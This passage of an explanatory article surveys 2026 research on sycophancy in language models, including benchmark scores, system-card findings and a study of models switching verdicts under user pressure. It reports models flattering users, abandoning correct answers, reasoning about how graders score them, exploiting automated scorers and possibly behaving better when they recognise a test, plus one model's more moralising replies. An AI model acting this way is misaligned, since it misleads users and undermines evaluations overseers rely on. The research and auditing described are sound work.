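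Some newer models do well on other tests. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied by the user's wording. In ordinary conversation, scores for current flagship models ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But all 18 models tested, including those with low scores in conversation, went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the prompt was an instruction.

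Developers publish the results of their own tests of a model in a *system card*. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 1.60 on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, across about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but reports that discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies had become slightly more common. The correction may have gone too far in some conversations, though the card's summary doesn't give a cause.

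Sycophancy hasn't fallen steadily in every model family. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for the 2.5 generation and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small. In random pairs with one answer from each of those generations, the 2.5 answer would be the more sycophantic only 19 percentage points more often than the 2.0 answer.

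Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, give a reason to distrust any single sycophancy score. They tested 11 leading models by replaying short conversations in which a model had judged whether someone's action was wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without taking a side, and asked the model to answer again. A control version left out only the user's objection. For four of the models, the table shows how much more often they changed their verdict than in the control, in percentage points.

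| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 in the right-hand column, as Anthropic's card would suggest, but much more sycophantic in the left-hand column. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to stated opinions was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to challenges (−0.01 on average). Results for different wordings of the same kind of objection were strongly correlated (above 0.8). Claude Opus 5 was unaffected when the user stated an opinion or mildly questioned its answer.

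The results look more like separate habits than one general habit of pleasing people. If ratings had taught these models a general habit, we would expect the same models to give in to both kinds of objection. The results don't rule out rater modelling, however, because a stated opinion reveals much more about what the user wants to hear than a bare challenge does.

The effects also varied widely around the averages, depending on the question. They were nearly 40 points larger when a model had given differing answers to the same question asked repeatedly. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was most divided, an opposing opinion raised its rate of switching by about 92 points. These stories had no agreed right answer, so changing a verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic problems, which do have right answers, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave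 up correct answers without showing any new work.

All these studies measured finished products, so they can show whether a model flatters people, but not whether it learned this from ratings, example answers or internet text.

### Models that reason about their graders

Anthropic's system cards also describe behaviour that looks more like rater modelling. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic noted "a tendency for the model to reason about how its outputs will be graded", which seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of such reasoning significant and said the model did not always put it into words. The card for the earlier Mythos Preview has a section on unspoken awareness of graders in training transcripts.

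This is evidence that released models represent the process that scores them. It is weaker evidence that they represent human raters, because in much of today's training the scorer is automated, and a model can exploit its weaknesses without knowing what people find persuasive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked, but that scorer was also automated.

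To connect these reports to rater bias, a developer would have to show that the model's answers change when it predicts that a person rather than a program will grade them, and that the changes match the mistakes that person is likely to make. Otherwise, the model could be reasoning about graders simply to work out what the task requires.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions how much system cards can establish. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and many of the automated evaluators belong to the same model family, so they may share the model's assumptions. The paper argues that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

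Awareness of tests could also make the sycophancy scores look better than they should. Sonnet 5 improved on sycophancy, but Anthropic also found it significantly more likely than earlier models to state that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a sycophancy test might avoid flattery during the test but not elsewhere. No one has shown that this explains Sonnet 5's improvement, but a developer could check by comparing test results with a sample of ordinary conversations.

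### Why successful exploits are hard to see

Outsiders can't settle most of these questions, because companies rarely publish their ratings, their reward models or the model versions they rejected. The failures that become public are also a biased sample. GPT-4o's flattery was easier to notice because people can recognise gushing praise in a single conversation. An invented reference that fools a rater will probably fool most users too, and they have no reason to report an answer they believe.

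In the GPT-4o case, training on users' reactions probably harmed a major product, and OpenAI noticed and began to undo the change within four days. The case doesn't show what share of such failures companies catch, because the public record would look much the same if this had been the only serious exploit that year or if nine others had gone unnoticed.

A developer could estimate that share by training test models to use known exploits and putting them through its normal launch review without warning the reviewers. Marks and colleagues ran a similar auditing exercise, in which the one team without access to the training data failed to find the cause. Users and outside researchers usually don't have that access either.
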